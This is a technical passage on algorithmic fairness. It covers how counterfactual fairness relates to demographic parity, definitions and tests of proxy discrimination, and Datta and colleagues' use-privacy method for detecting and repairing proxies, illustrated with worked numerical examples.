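Counterfactual fairness also rules out using variables that many people would allow. In model A of the Berkeley example, the committee ignores sex. But if the women who applied to arts had been men, some would have chosen science, and their overall chance of admission would have been 38 per cent instead of 10 per cent. The committee therefore fails the test. To pass, it would have to stop admitting science applicants at a higher rate, or judge people by their underlying inclination towards science instead of the department they chose.

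Bhadane and colleagues prove that, if there are no hidden common causes, every counterfactually fair admissions process at Berkeley satisfies demographic parity. The gap in the campus totals would then be enough to show that the process was counterfactually unfair, regardless of the figures for each department.

The appendix to *Counterfactual Fairness* treats women's higher rejection rate as acceptable if applicants control their choice of course, so it does not endorse that verdict. For such cases it offers a path-dependent definition, which here holds the department fixed. Under this definition, model A passes, while model B fails because its committee favours men. The basic definition treats every path as unfair, so the analyst does not have to sort fair paths from unfair ones.

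### When counterfactual fairness implies parity

Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness is "basically" the same as demographic parity, a much simpler requirement that needs no causal model. The two halves of their argument depend on different assumptions.

The first half starts from a counterfactually fair predictor and averages the definition over everyone in group a. This shows that the predictions the group actually receives have the same distribution as those it would receive with attribute a′. If the background variables have the same distribution in both groups, this is also the distribution of predictions that group a′ actually receives. The two groups' predictions therefore have the same distribution, which is demographic parity.

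In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), a co-author of the original paper, accepts this for the simplest case. Silva points out that the definition also lets a predictor use variables that are correlated with the attribute but not affected by it. In the earlier example with age, a rule that admits everyone over 20 is counterfactually fair, but it admits more men because more of them are over 20. Path-dependent definitions, which allow some effects of the attribute, do not imply parity either.

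*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) argues that selection can also make the background variables differ between groups. In one of its examples, a disability makes study so hard that only exceptional people with it apply to law school. To illustrate with the entrance test, suppose that the disability (A = 1) lowers scores by eight points, and that U averages 0 among applicants without it and 6 among those with it. Their average scores are then 50 and 48. An analyst who sees only applicants, and assumes that U has the same distribution in both groups, will estimate that the disability lowers scores by two points. Under that model, the applicant who scored 47 would have scored 49 without the disability, but she would actually have scored 55.

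A rule that is fair under the analyst's model adds two points to disabled applicants' scores, which makes the group averages equal. A rule that is fair under the true model adds eight points, which puts disabled applicants ahead on average. Fawkes and colleagues prove a general version of this result for attributes such as sex at birth, which is close to random in the whole population. They show that predictors that are fair under the true model are guaranteed to satisfy parity among the selected people only if selection keeps the groups comparable.

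Silva responds to the disability example by arguing that a disabled candidate would still rank at least as high as another candidate with the same score. This is true even under the analyst's model, but the disabled candidate gets only two points of credit instead of the eight they are due.

Sometimes an analyst can show that selection has broken the assumption. The Adult census data contain far fewer women than men. Given this imbalance, Fawkes and colleagues calculate that the groups could be comparable only if every woman, whatever her circumstances, had at most a 47.5 per cent chance of inclusion. But the data include every woman in the census who met fixed conditions on hours and earnings.

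### When parity implies counterfactual fairness

In the other half of their argument, Rosenblatt and Witter start from a predictor that satisfies parity and turn it into a counterfactually fair one. They treat the predictor's output as the background variable in a causal model and define a new predictor that repeats it. Parity makes this variable independent of the attribute, so changing the attribute does not change the new predictor's output. They call the causal model "trivial" and acknowledge that they are free to choose any model.

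This freedom makes the result much weaker than it sounds. Suppose a school admits the best 30 per cent of applicants with A = 0 and a random 30 per cent of those with A = 1. The rule satisfies parity, and it counts as counterfactually fair under the trivial model, which treats "admitted" as a trait each applicant already had. Under the entrance-test model, an outstanding applicant with A = 1 has a 30 per cent chance of admission but would certainly have been admitted with A = 0. Silva objects that the proof confuses a mathematical construct with a real cause, which is right if counterfactual fairness is meant to describe what would have happened to people. The theorem is correct, but it shows only that any predictor satisfying parity is counterfactually fair under some model.

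Fixing the causal graph would not rescue the equivalence. In Silva's counterexample, what raises a person's score above the group average may depend on which group they are in. Applied to the entrance test, the score is 50 + U₀ for people with A = 0 and 42 + U₁ for people with A = 1, where U₀ and U₁ follow the same bell curve around zero. Adding eight points for A = 1 gives both groups the same distribution, so parity holds. The applicant who scored 47 has an adjusted score of 55 and a U₁ of 5. Her expected score with A = 0 depends on the correlation ρ between U₀ and U₁:

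| Correlation ρ | Adjusted score now | Expected score with A = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 52.5 |
| 0 | 55 | 50 |

The rule is counterfactually fair only if ρ is 1, meaning that the same background variable applies in both worlds. No experiment can measure ρ, just as none could detect the reversed interviews in the Berkeley model. Silva agrees that parity can lead to counterfactual fairness if an analyst assumes a single shared variable, as the original entrance-test equation does, but the result then depends on that causal assumption.

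This objection does not affect Rosenblatt and Witter's practical results. On the law school data, they tried two methods that give each student roughly the same standing in the whole population as in their own group, with errors of 0.919 and 0.921, compared with 0.936 for the predictor based on knowledge. A school that wants only parity can therefore achieve it with more accurate predictions and without a causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter also found that the various methods ranked a sample of 40 Black men very differently, and they count this instability against counterfactual fairness. Silva shows that an ordinary regression's ranking also agrees poorly with students' true grades, because the data contain so little information about who will do well, so departing from that ranking is not much of a fault.

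Another way to get from parity to counterfactual fairness is to assume faithfulness, which rules out causal effects that exactly cancel. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, combine it with the assumption that the attribute does not affect the true outcome. The matching group measure then depends on how the data arose:

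| How the data arose | Equivalent group measure |
|---|---|
| Race affects whether police record a crime, but not whether a person commits one | demographic parity |
| The outcome and the attribute affect who enters the data | equalised odds |
| The predictors and the attribute affect who enters the data | calibration |

The eight-point bonus breaks faithfulness because it works by cancelling the penalty. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) reports another case where faithfulness appears to fail. On two collections of face photographs, CelebA and LFW, training methods designed for group fairness barely improved counterfactual fairness.

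### Parity among people of equal ability

A newer result replaces overall parity with parity among people who share the same hidden trait. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, consider a student's ability, V, which is independent of the sensitive attribute. Ability, the attribute and chance events together determine the student's coursework, from which a predictor estimates future grades. They assume that V can be calculated exactly from the coursework and the attribute. Under their version of the counterfactual, a predictor is counterfactually fair exactly when

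P(Ŷ ≤ y | V = v, A = a) = P(Ŷ ≤ y | V = v, A = a′)

for every y and v and every pair of groups. Equally able students must face the same distribution of predictions whatever their group.

The equivalence depends on how the counterfactual treats the chance events. The usual counterfactual keeps them fixed, so a student whose neighbour distracted them from their homework would have had the same neighbour as a member of the other group. Generali Lince and colleagues redraw the chance events to average out such luck. The counterfactual student is then a random member of the other group with the same ability, and the equation follows.

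The coin-tossing committee described earlier is fair if the counterfactual uses a new coin toss, but unfair if it keeps the original one, because changing an applicant's sex can then reverse the result.

Because ability (V) is independent of the sensitive attribute, parity at every level of ability guarantees overall parity, but the reverse is not true. The paper demonstrates this with artificial data in which ability raises the recorded feature in one group and lowers it in the other. A method that enforces only overall parity matches high values in one group with high values in the other, so it treats able students in one group like weak students in the other. This method removed the overall gap but left a quarter of the original unfairness among equally able people. The paper's own method, which aligns the groups' predictions within narrow bands of V, removed both the overall gap and the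 unfairness among equally able people.

In the law school data, with V estimated by the Level 2 model, the overall-parity method left 9 per cent of the original unfairness between Black and White students, and the new method left 1 per cent. Both methods had errors about 5 per cent higher than the unconstrained predictor's. When a neural network estimated V instead, the overall-parity method made the unfairness almost 17 times as large as it was originally. The new method cut it to a fifth of the original but left 77 per cent of the overall gap between the groups. A gap this large suggests that the network's estimate of ability differed by race.

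## When another variable stands in for the sensitive one

An estimate of ability that differs by race can bring race into a decision even if nobody records race. A proxy is a variable that stands in for a sensitive attribute in this way. Because proxies are common, deleting the attribute from the data seldom removes the information about it.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured how much information about the sensitive attribute remains in the other variables. They trained a classifier to predict the attribute from those variables in datasets that fairness researchers often use. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

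| Data | Attribute to predict | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | sex | 0.998 |
| Adult census records | marital status | 0.989 |
| US communities and crime | ethnicity | 0.985 |
| Adult census records | sex | 0.935 |
| Photographs of skin conditions | skin type | 0.895 |
| German credit records | age | 0.794 |
| COMPAS | race | 0.694 |
| Folktables census records | ethnicity | 0.682 |

A learning algorithm will use what other variables reveal about a sensitive attribute if that helps to predict the labels in the training data. Ceccon and colleagues relabelled all the high-earning women in the Adult training data as low earners, then trained a model without sex as an input. When trained on the original labels, the model had correctly identified high-earning men more often than high-earning women, by 8 percentage points. After the relabelling, the difference was 55 points. The same change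 to the Folktables data, where the other columns are poor predictors of ethnicity, raised the difference only from 5 points to 9. Biased labels did less damage when the researchers removed the strongest predictors of the sensitive attribute one at a time.

Text can reveal sensitive attributes too. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, gave language models 4,100 anonymised résumés written for Singapore. The models could infer ethnicity from the languages an applicant listed and gender from hobbies and activities. They favoured résumés with details typical of Chinese and Caucasian men.

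### The elements of proxy discrimination

The word "proxy" can mean that a variable could replace the sensitive attribute or that a decision rule actually uses it as a replacement. Tschantz separates these claims and several others into seven elements. They can be illustrated with the lender from the earlier zip code example, which approves 70 per cent of applicants from the north of a city and 30 per cent from the south without reading their race.

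| Element | In the lender's case |
|---|---|
| Capacity | Zip code predicts race. |
| Proxy use | Zip code affects the decision. |
| Attribute unused | Race does not enter the rule. |
| Group difference | The lender approves 60% of White and 40% of Black applicants. |
| Consequential use | Using zip code causes the group difference. |
| Capacity-induced use | The lender uses zip code because it predicts race. |
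| Substitution | The lender uses zip code because it cannot use race. |

The last three elements are second-order, meaning they concern whether one relationship causes another. The lender's use of zip code is consequential, because approving half the applicants in each part of the city would remove the gap. The records do not show whether the other two elements hold. If homes in the south flood more often, the lender might use zip code regardless of what it knew about race.

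A variable often carries information about a sensitive trait that a system does not use. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) points out that photographs of faces reveal skin colour, but a face-recognition system does not necessarily use it to disadvantage anyone. Showing that a system does use such information requires separate evidence. *Beyond the Name* (2026), which tests nine language models on 620 résumés, warns that an apparent preference for one group may come from the audit itself, for example because a model tends to choose whichever résumé comes first.

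The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz reserve the term "proxy discrimination" for capacity-induced use. Weerts and colleagues illustrate their definition with an insurer that uses membership of a patient support group to predict health costs. Membership is useful because it reveals who has the gene mutation that causes Huntington's disease. An insurer that already knew who had the mutation would learn nothing more from membership, whereas one that knew only who belonged to the group could still improve its predictions by learning who had the mutation. Tschantz treats this asymmetry as a statistical test for capacity-induced use. By contrast, suppose that education, which makes people less religious in the earlier example, also widens their vocabulary. An employer that judges applicants by vocabulary will then reject more believers, but vocabulary is useful because it reveals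 education. Prince and Schwarcz would call this indirect discrimination but not proxy discrimination.

An auditor can look for substitution by putting the sensitive attribute back into the model and refitting it. If adding race sharply reduces the weight on zip code, zip code was partly standing in for race. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) proposes this test for New York's insurance rules, which require insurers to show that customers' characteristics do not serve as proxies for protected classes. Tschantz explains how the test can mislead. If two variables predict the outcome equally well, ridge regression (a method that discourages large weights) may give each a weight of 0.5 when both are in the model, but a weight of 1 when only one is. Each variable then looks like a proxy for the other, and determining which one is the proxy requires knowledge of the subject.

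### Three tests of capacity

The simplest test of whether a variable stands in for the sensitive attribute is whether the two are correlated. The result depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a correlation that is strong in the United States, absent in Georgia, and strong in Atlanta. An auditor of a hiring tool that is sold worldwide but used mostly in Atlanta would have to decide which population to use for the test.

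Kilbertus and colleagues instead define a proxy as any variable that the attribute affects, directly or through other variables, and that the analyst chooses to label as a proxy. They expect analysts to choose observable variables, such as names, that correlate strongly with the attribute and should not affect the decision.

Chockler and Halpern ask whether an input reveals more about the attribute than the allowed variables already do. Let X be one or more sensitive facts, A any set of allowed inputs and B any set of inputs that the regulator has not allowed. The bank's system has no forbidden proxies if

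|P(X = x | A = a) − P(X = x | B = b, A = a)| / sd(X) < ε

for every choice of these sets and values that enough applicants share. The regulator calculates the probabilities from the bank's own applicants and sets the threshold ε. Dividing by the standard deviation of X, sd(X), puts the differences on a common scale. The regulator may also merge values, for instance by testing ages 30 to 40 together.

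The following cases use invented numbers, with two groups of equal size in each:

- **Zip code and race.** As before, three-quarters of White applicants and one-quarter of Black applicants live in the north.
- **A sickle-cell gene test and race.** The test is positive for 8 per cent of Black people and 0.5 per cent of White people.
- **Parents' religion and religion.** Nine in ten people keep the religion of their parents.
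- **Pet ownership and sex.** Half the men and half the women earn a high salary. Among men, 90 per cent of high earners and 10 per cent of low earners own a pet. Among women, half of each do.

In the last column of the table, salary is the only allowed variable, and it matters only for pet ownership.

| Suspected proxy | Correlation with the attribute | Descendant of the attribute? | Largest value in Chockler and Halpern's test |
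|---|---|---|---|
| Zip code | 0.50 | Only if race affects address | 0.50 |
| Sickle-cell test | 0.19 | No | 0.88 |
| Parents' religion | 0.80 | No | 0.80 |
| Pet ownership | 0 | Only if sex affects who owns pets | 0.67 |

Pet ownership alone can't be used to predict sex, because half of men and half of women own a pet. But among high earners without a pet, only one in six is a man. Chockler and Halpern devised this case to show that a variable can be uninformative by itself but informative when combined with others. A test for correlation between pet ownership and sex would miss the problem. The descent test would catch it if the analyst drew an arrow from sex to pet ownership, but the equal ownership rates give no reason to draw one.

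The descent test also misses parents' religion, because it is a cause of the applicant's religion rather than an effect. Tschantz raises a similar objection using two variables that share a cause. An employer who wants workers with low healthcare costs could ask which applicants are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health lowers costs and makes people willing to gather carts, but neither of these causes the other. The descent test therefore suits someone who objects only to using the effects of a person's attribute, but it is a poor way to find every variable that could identify a group.

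The sickle-cell test has little correlation with race because few people test positive, yet 94 per cent of those who do are Black. Tschantz finds it odd to call the test a proxy for race when a clinic uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia. Chockler and Halpern's method avoids that label if the regulator allows the test for that purpose. A lender's use of the same test would be much harder to justify, although the test reveals just as much about race, so how much a variable reveals about race cannot by itself show whether a use is wrong.

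### Rare values and cut-offs

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, argues that averages do not detect revealing values of this kind. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, generated artificial data in which one group made up 91 per cent of the people in a narrow range of a feature, even though the correlation between the feature and the group was only 0.02.

Sharma's alternative is to find the value, or range of values, that reveals most about group membership, measured by how many times more common it is among members than among everyone else. This ratio is 16 for a positive sickle-cell test, 9 for parents' religion and 3 for living in the south. Using a ratio avoids a problem with fixed percentages, which make proxies for small minorities much harder to detect. A rule that counts a value as a proxy when 95 per cent of the people who have it belong to the group requires a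 ratio of 19 if the group is half the population, but 614 if the group is 3 per cent of it.

Someone still has to choose the cut-off, and regulators have not set one. Sharma uses 19 in one experiment, which would clear all three examples, and 3 in another, which would flag them all. The method also examines one feature at a time, so it would give pet ownership a ratio of 1 and clear it.

### Removing a proxy's influence

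Kilbertus and colleagues find it easier to make sense of changing a person's name or address than their race, so they define proxy discrimination by an intervention on the proxy. A decision rule does not discriminate through a proxy P if P has no total effect on the decision, that is, if

P(decision | do(P = p)) = P(decision | do(P = p′))

for every pair of values p and p′.

Suppose an employer scores applicants by their punctuality in their last job and their distance from work in kilometres. Distance is a proxy for a group whose members live further out. The variable "group" is 1 for members and 0 for others, and U₁ and U₂ are independent background variables that average zero. The equations are:

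distance ← 6 + 4 × group + U₁

punctuality ← 80 − 2 × distance − 8 × group + U₂

score ← a × distance + b × punctuality

The employer has to choose a and b. Leaving distance out of the score would not be enough, because each extra kilometre lowers punctuality by two points. (If the proxy affected none of the other inputs, leaving it out would work.) The procedure of Kilbertus and colleagues has four steps:

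1. Replace the equation for distance with distance = p.
2. Substitute the other equations into the score, which becomes (a − 2b) × p + b × (80 − 8 × group + U₂).
3. Choose the weights so that p has no effect. This requires a = 2b.
4. Use past records to choose b, the only weight left, so that the score predicts job performance as well as possible.

With b = 1, the score is punctuality + 2 × distance. Someone outside the group with U₂ = 0 has a punctuality of 68 at 6 kilometres and 60 at 10 kilometres, but scores 80 at both distances. The employer has to use the proxy, distance, in the score to cancel its influence.

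The general form of the rule is R = λ(X − βP), where X is the feature, β is the effect of the proxy P on X, and λ is a free weight. In this example, β is −2. Regressing punctuality on distance gives β only if group has no effect on distance or no direct effect on punctuality. Otherwise, the estimate also reflects the direct effect of group on punctuality. If half the applicants belong to the group and U₁ has a standard deviation of 2, the regression gives −3. The employer would then use punctuality + 3 × distance, and each extra kilometre would raise an applicant's score by one point.

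Even the correct rule leaves members of the group eight points behind on average, because it removes only the influence of distance. It also treats equally punctual people differently. An applicant with a punctuality of 60 scores 72 if they live 6 kilometres away and 80 if they live 10 kilometres away. The rule therefore fails a stricter standard that Kilbertus and colleagues define, "individual proxy discrimination", which compares people with the same features.

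### Broad and narrow definitions

If any correlation with the sensitive variable makes another variable a proxy, almost everything a lender or employer records is one. Counting only the variables that the decision rule uses would exclude few of them, because some learning algorithms give a small weight to every feature that helps at all. In the earlier hiring example, education, the employment gap and salary would all be proxies for sex. Tschantz concludes that a precise ban on proxy discrimination would have to either use an "artificially narrow" definition or forbid almost all classification.

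Chockler and Halpern's threshold excludes weak proxies, but testing every combination of inputs is impractical and would produce false positives. Thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets, before counting their possible values. If a regulator tested 10,000 groups of applicants at the usual 5 per cent significance level, about 500 would appear to reveal the attribute by chance. Tschantz calls searching until something turns up "proxy fishing". Chockler and Halpern expect machine learning to make the search manageable but leave that to future work. They also worry that a bank's software might find patterns that the regulator's software misses.

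Exact correspondence, which British courts found in the cases on pregnancy and retirement age, is a much narrower test because everyone the criterion disadvantages must belong to the group. The EU's Court of Justice is somewhat less strict. Weerts and colleagues cite its finding that a workplace ban on large religious, political or philosophical signs could be direct discrimination, even though some people wear such signs for political reasons.

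A narrow test can miss combinations of variables if it examines them one at a time. Weerts and colleagues imagine a boys' school that later admitted girls. Neither having attended the school nor being over a certain age reveals a person's sex, but together they can show that the person is a man. They note that courts have not yet decided how complicated a combination can be and still count.

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, found a much larger combination in real data. They trained a model to predict violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities from 90 variables, after removing those that directly measured race. The variable most closely tied to a community's racial make-up had a squared correlation of 0.73 with it, while a combination of 58 variables reached 0.85. An auditor who checked the variables separately would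 have underestimated how much the model could reveal about race.

### Where an auditor should start

Predicting the attribute from all the inputs together, as Ceccon and colleagues did, is a sensible way to begin. It catches combinations of inputs that reveal the attribute, and it shows which datasets need the closest examination. High predictability is most worrying when the labels may also be biased, as arrest records may be. Low predictability is weaker evidence, because a better classifier might find a pattern that the auditor's missed.

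The auditor then needs to know which proxies affect decisions. Yeom and colleagues rank them by two numbers, association with the attribute and influence on the score. They search the parts of a linear model, which can include all or some of each input's contribution. Influence is the variance of the part divided by the variance of the whole score. For linear models, an optimisation program finds the strongest proxies in under a second without trying every subset. (Finding proxies inside other kinds of program is harder, and belongs with the discussion of privacy.)

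Yeom and colleagues found that the combination of 58 variables in the crime model had an influence of 0.34. They also approximated a model that Chicago's police used to predict who would be involved in a shooting. In that approximation, no part with an association of 0.04 or more with race had an influence above 0.05. Based on the ranking, an auditor with time for only one of the models should examine the crime model.

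Some strong proxies will be allowed variables, and the auditor can set these aside. In the Chicago model, gang membership accounted for much of the association with race. But allowing a variable should not excuse every combination that contains it, as the salary and pet ownership example shows. Yeom and colleagues therefore excuse a combination only if it would not be a proxy without the allowed variable and is not much more closely associated with the attribute than the allowed variable alone.

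To find out whether a proxy causes a gap between groups, the auditor can replace everyone's value for the proxy with the average and run the model again. If the gap shrinks, the model's use of the proxy contributes to it. Tschantz notes that retraining the model without the proxy is a different test, because the algorithm may find a substitute. An auditor who wants to know whether deleting the proxy would help should retrain the model.

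The order of these checks depends on the complaint. Someone concerned about unequal results should begin with the proxies that cause the largest group differences. Someone who objects that an employer is doing indirectly what it may not do directly should first ask whether the employer uses a variable because it reveals the attribute. An auditor may also be able to compare the model with an alternative. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* proposes that if two models are equally accurate, the law should prefer the one whose variables have less total power to reveal the attribute. This rule needs no cut-off, but the choice is harder if the less revealing model is also less accurate. For such cases, the article suggests that lawmakers develop limits on proxy power over time.

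## Privacy as a limit on how information is used

Privacy rules face the same problem with proxies as discrimination rules. A rule can limit what an organisation knows about people, or it can limit how the organisation uses that knowledge. In 2012, privacy advocates criticised the American retailer Target for using purchase records to predict which customers were pregnant, and then marketing baby products to them. A rule against knowing who was pregnant would have been hard to enforce, because Target had obtained the records legitimately and anyone who holds such records can make the prediction.

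Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, propose a limit on use instead. A system should "simulate ignorance" of a sensitive fact, which means deciding as if it could not infer the fact, even if it could. A program violates what they call use privacy if it contains a step that meets three conditions:

- The result of the step is strongly associated with the sensitive fact.
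- The result influences the program's output.
- A human judge considers this use inappropriate.

### Four versions of the retailer

Datta and colleagues explain the definition with four imaginary retailers. To add numbers to their example, suppose each retailer has 1,000 customers, 100 of whom are pregnant. At each, 100 customers have bought both prenatal vitamins and unscented lotion, and 80 of these are pregnant. Half of the customers in every group look at advertisements.

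- With explicit use, the retailer reads pregnancy from its pharmacy's prescription records and advertises baby products to pregnant customers.
- With inferred use, it advertises to the 100 customers who bought vitamins and lotion.
- With no use, it advertises to 100 customers who bought from a mixture of products, such as vitamins and camping gear, that is unrelated to pregnancy. Ten of them are pregnant.
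- With masked use, it advertises to buyers of vitamins and lotion who look at advertisements, and also to everyone else who ignores them.

The masked retailer sends advertisements to half of its pregnant customers and half of the others, so an auditor comparing the two groups would find no difference. But the people who see the advertisements are the ones who bought vitamins and lotion, and most of them are pregnant. The no-use retailer also treats the groups equally, but its program has no step that uses purchases to pick out customers who are likely to be pregnant. The auditor has to look inside the program to tell the two retailers apart.

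### Measuring association and influence

Let Z be the sensitive fact and U the result of a step in the program. Datta and colleagues measure their association by normalised mutual information:

d(U, Z) = 1 − [H(U | Z) + H(Z | U)] / H(U, Z)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty. H(U, Z) is the uncertainty about the pair, H(U | Z) is the uncertainty about U that remains once Z is known, and H(Z | U) is the uncertainty about Z that remains once U is known. The measure of association is 0 if U and Z are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For the purchase of vitamins and lotion, it is 1 − (0.21 + 0.21)/0.68, or 0.38.

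To measure influence, take two customers at random, replace the first customer's result at this step with the second's, and leave the rest of the first customer's file alone. Influence is the probability that the output changes:

ι = P(output(X, U(X)) ≠ output(X, U(X′)))

X and X′ are the two customers' files. In the inferred and masked versions, the output changes whenever the two results differ, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

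| Version | Association of advertisements with pregnancy | Association of the step with pregnancy | Influence of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Inferred use | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| No use | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Masked use | 0 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

A program has (ε, δ)-proxy use if some step has an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ. With both thresholds at 0.1, the auditor would flag every version except "no use".

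The association measure works in both directions because otherwise almost any program that read purchase histories would count as using pregnancy. A full purchase history may predict pregnancy very well, but pregnancy does not predict the full history, so the history as a whole gets a low score. The drawback is that the measure also gives low scores to rare but revealing facts. The sickle-cell test in the previous section would score only 0.02, although a positive result is strong evidence of race.

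The influence threshold has a similar weakness. If one customer in ten is pregnant, a yes-or-no step that picks out pregnant customers cannot have an influence above 0.18. A regulator who set δ at 0.2 would clear even the retailer that reads pregnancy directly from prescriptions. The thresholds therefore have to depend on how common the sensitive fact is. Datta and colleagues leave the human judge to choose them by balancing privacy against usefulness.

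### Four requirements that conflict

It would be simpler to define proxy use by a program's behaviour alone, meaning the output it gives for each input. Datta and colleagues prove that no such definition can meet four reasonable requirements:

- **Explicit use.** If the sensitive fact is an input and changing it can change the output, the program uses the fact.
- **Preprocessing.** If a program uses the fact, it still does after someone replaces one of its inputs with a calculation that always gives the same value.
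- **Dummy.** Adding or removing an input that never affects the output makes no difference.
- **Independence.** If the inputs are independent of the fact, the program does not use it.

The proof uses three yes-or-no variables. Let Z be 1 if a customer is pregnant and 0 otherwise, and suppose for simplicity that half the customers are pregnant. Let X be the result of a coin toss (0 or 1) recorded in each customer's file, and let Y be 1 if X and Z differ and 0 if they match. Any two of these variables are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

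1. A program reads Y and Z, and sends an advertisement if they differ. Changing Z changes the output, so by the explicit-use requirement the program uses pregnancy.
2. Add X as an input that does nothing, then replace Y with the calculation "do X and Z differ?". By the dummy and preprocessing requirements, the program still uses pregnancy.
3. Pregnancy now enters the calculation twice and cancels out. The output always equals X, so Z has become a dummy input and can go.
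4. What remains is a program that sends advertisements according to a coin toss. By the first three requirements it uses pregnancy, and by the independence requirement it does not.

Datta and colleagues respond by defining a step as an expression in the program's code, which the auditor tests by substituting a different value for it. The version that compares X with Z and then compares the result with Z counts as using pregnancy because it contains an influential reference to it, while the version that reads only X does not. All four requirements hold when they are stated in terms of the program's text, but two programs whose outputs match for every customer can now get different verdicts.

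This can affect harmless programs. Suppose each customer buys one of four products, all equally popular. Pregnant customers buy vitamins or lotion, and the others buy wine or camping gear. A retailer advertises to everyone who bought vitamins or camping gear, so whether a customer gets the ad is unrelated to pregnancy. If the code checks whether the purchase is on a list of these two products, there is nothing to flag. If it checks for vitamins and camping gear separately and joins the results with "or", the vitamins check has an association of 0.21 and an influence of 0.31, and the human judge would have to dismiss the finding.

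The more serious weakness is that a dishonest company can rewrite its program to evade the definition. The masked retailer could replace its rule with a table that lists the decision for every combination of purchases and attention to advertisements, so that no separate step predicts pregnancy. In a companion paper, *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They assume that the company cooperates and shares its code, so the method suits an internal audit better than an investigation of a company with something to hide.

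### Detection and repair

The detection procedure goes through the program one expression at a time. If an expression occurs more than once, it also tests every combination of the occurrences. It calculates each association and influence from a sample of people and reports every expression that reaches both thresholds. Datta and colleagues prove that it misses none, but only for proxies that appear as expressions in the code. Many weak proxies in different places could together have a large influence and escape detection. The procedure can regroup the terms of a sum, so it catches a proxy spread over several terms of a linear model. However, the number of possible groups doubles with each added term, which makes linear models slow to check.

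The human judge then looks at each reported expression. If the judge considers one inappropriate, the repair procedure removes it as follows:

1. Try replacing the expression, or some part of it, with a constant. If the expression is the condition of an "if" statement, also try this on the branches that follow.
2. For each part, find the constant that does least damage to accuracy.
3. Keep the replacements that bring the association or the influence below its threshold.
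4. Choose the most accurate of the resulting programs, and repeat until the judge objects to nothing that the detection procedure finds.

The procedure always ends because replacing the whole expression always works. In the masked retailer's program, the best constant for "bought vitamins and lotion" is "no", which leaves the decision unchanged for 90 per cent of customers. But the repaired program advertises only to people who ignore advertisements. Agreement with the original program can therefore be a poor guide to whether the repaired one is useful.

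### Proxies in real data

Datta and colleagues tested the procedure on models trained without the sensitive fact, and played the part of the human judge themselves.

| Data | Purpose of the model | Sensitive fact | Step found | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census records, about 48,000 people | finding high-income clients | marital status | aged 31 or under, of one sex, with no large capital loss | inappropriate |
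| Indonesian survey of women, 1987 | advertising contraceptives | religion | little education | possibly inappropriate |
| Portuguese school records, about 700 pupils | finding pupils who need help | alcohol use | little time spent studying | acceptable |
| US survey of about 10,000 families | advertising credit cards to people with student loans | health | number of children | possibly inappropriate |
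| The same survey | advertising to people who already have credit cards | health | income of $33,315 or less | acceptable |

In the Adult data, the procedure first found that the "relationship" variable discussed earlier was a proxy. After the researchers deleted that column and retrained the model, the learning algorithm built the combination in the table from three of the remaining columns. Deleting those three columns as well might have harmed the predictions. The repair procedure removed the combination and left most of the decision tree unchanged.

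The companion paper repeats the exercise with sex as the sensitive fact and a bank that grants loans based on predicted income. The model's first question was about relationship, which again revealed sex. The repair procedure kept that question and simplified a later one about education, which reduced the influence of relationship enough to pass. A bank that wanted to stop using relationship altogether would still have to remove it by hand.

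The companion paper also examines a promotion exam taken by 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, which led to the Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The promotion rule had an overall association of 0.044 with minority status, while its branches for lieutenants and captains had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. The paper takes the higher values in the branches as a sign of the disparity at issue in the case, which the overall result partly hid, but differences this small are weak evidence with so few people.

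To measure how much repair changes a model's predictions, Datta and colleagues trained one decision tree to predict pupils' grades and another to predict their alcohol use, then inserted the second at random points in the first. The detection procedure found the planted proxy every time. After repair, with both thresholds at 0.01, the share of pupils who received the same prediction as before fell linearly as the planted proxy's influence rose. Removing a minor proxy therefore changes few predictions. Some repairs changed none, because the original tree contained questions that did not affect its predictions. These figures measure agreement with the original model rather than accuracy.

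Testing whether a sensitive fact is used also requires data on it. A retailer that wants to prove it does not use pregnancy may first have to find out, or infer, which customers are pregnant. Datta and colleagues think this is justified because the auditor's purpose is different. That answer will not satisfy someone who objects to the retailer knowing about the pregnancy at all.

### Inference and use in language models

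The code of a large neural network consists mostly of arithmetic on millions or billions of numbers, so its individual expressions mean little to a human judge. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) looks for more meaningful steps using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split a language model's internal activity into separate features. The researchers picked out features whose descriptions concerned race or ethnicity, seven in a model with 2 billion parameters and nine in one with 9 billion. They estimated how much removing each feature would shift the model's answer between "yes" and "no" on medical questions, including whether to treat a patient's pain.

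This resembles the test for proxy use but uses features instead of expressions. It has the same weakness of depending on how the analyst divides up the program, since a different autoencoder could produce different features. The link with race also depends on descriptions the researchers checked by hand, whereas Datta and colleagues would measure an association.

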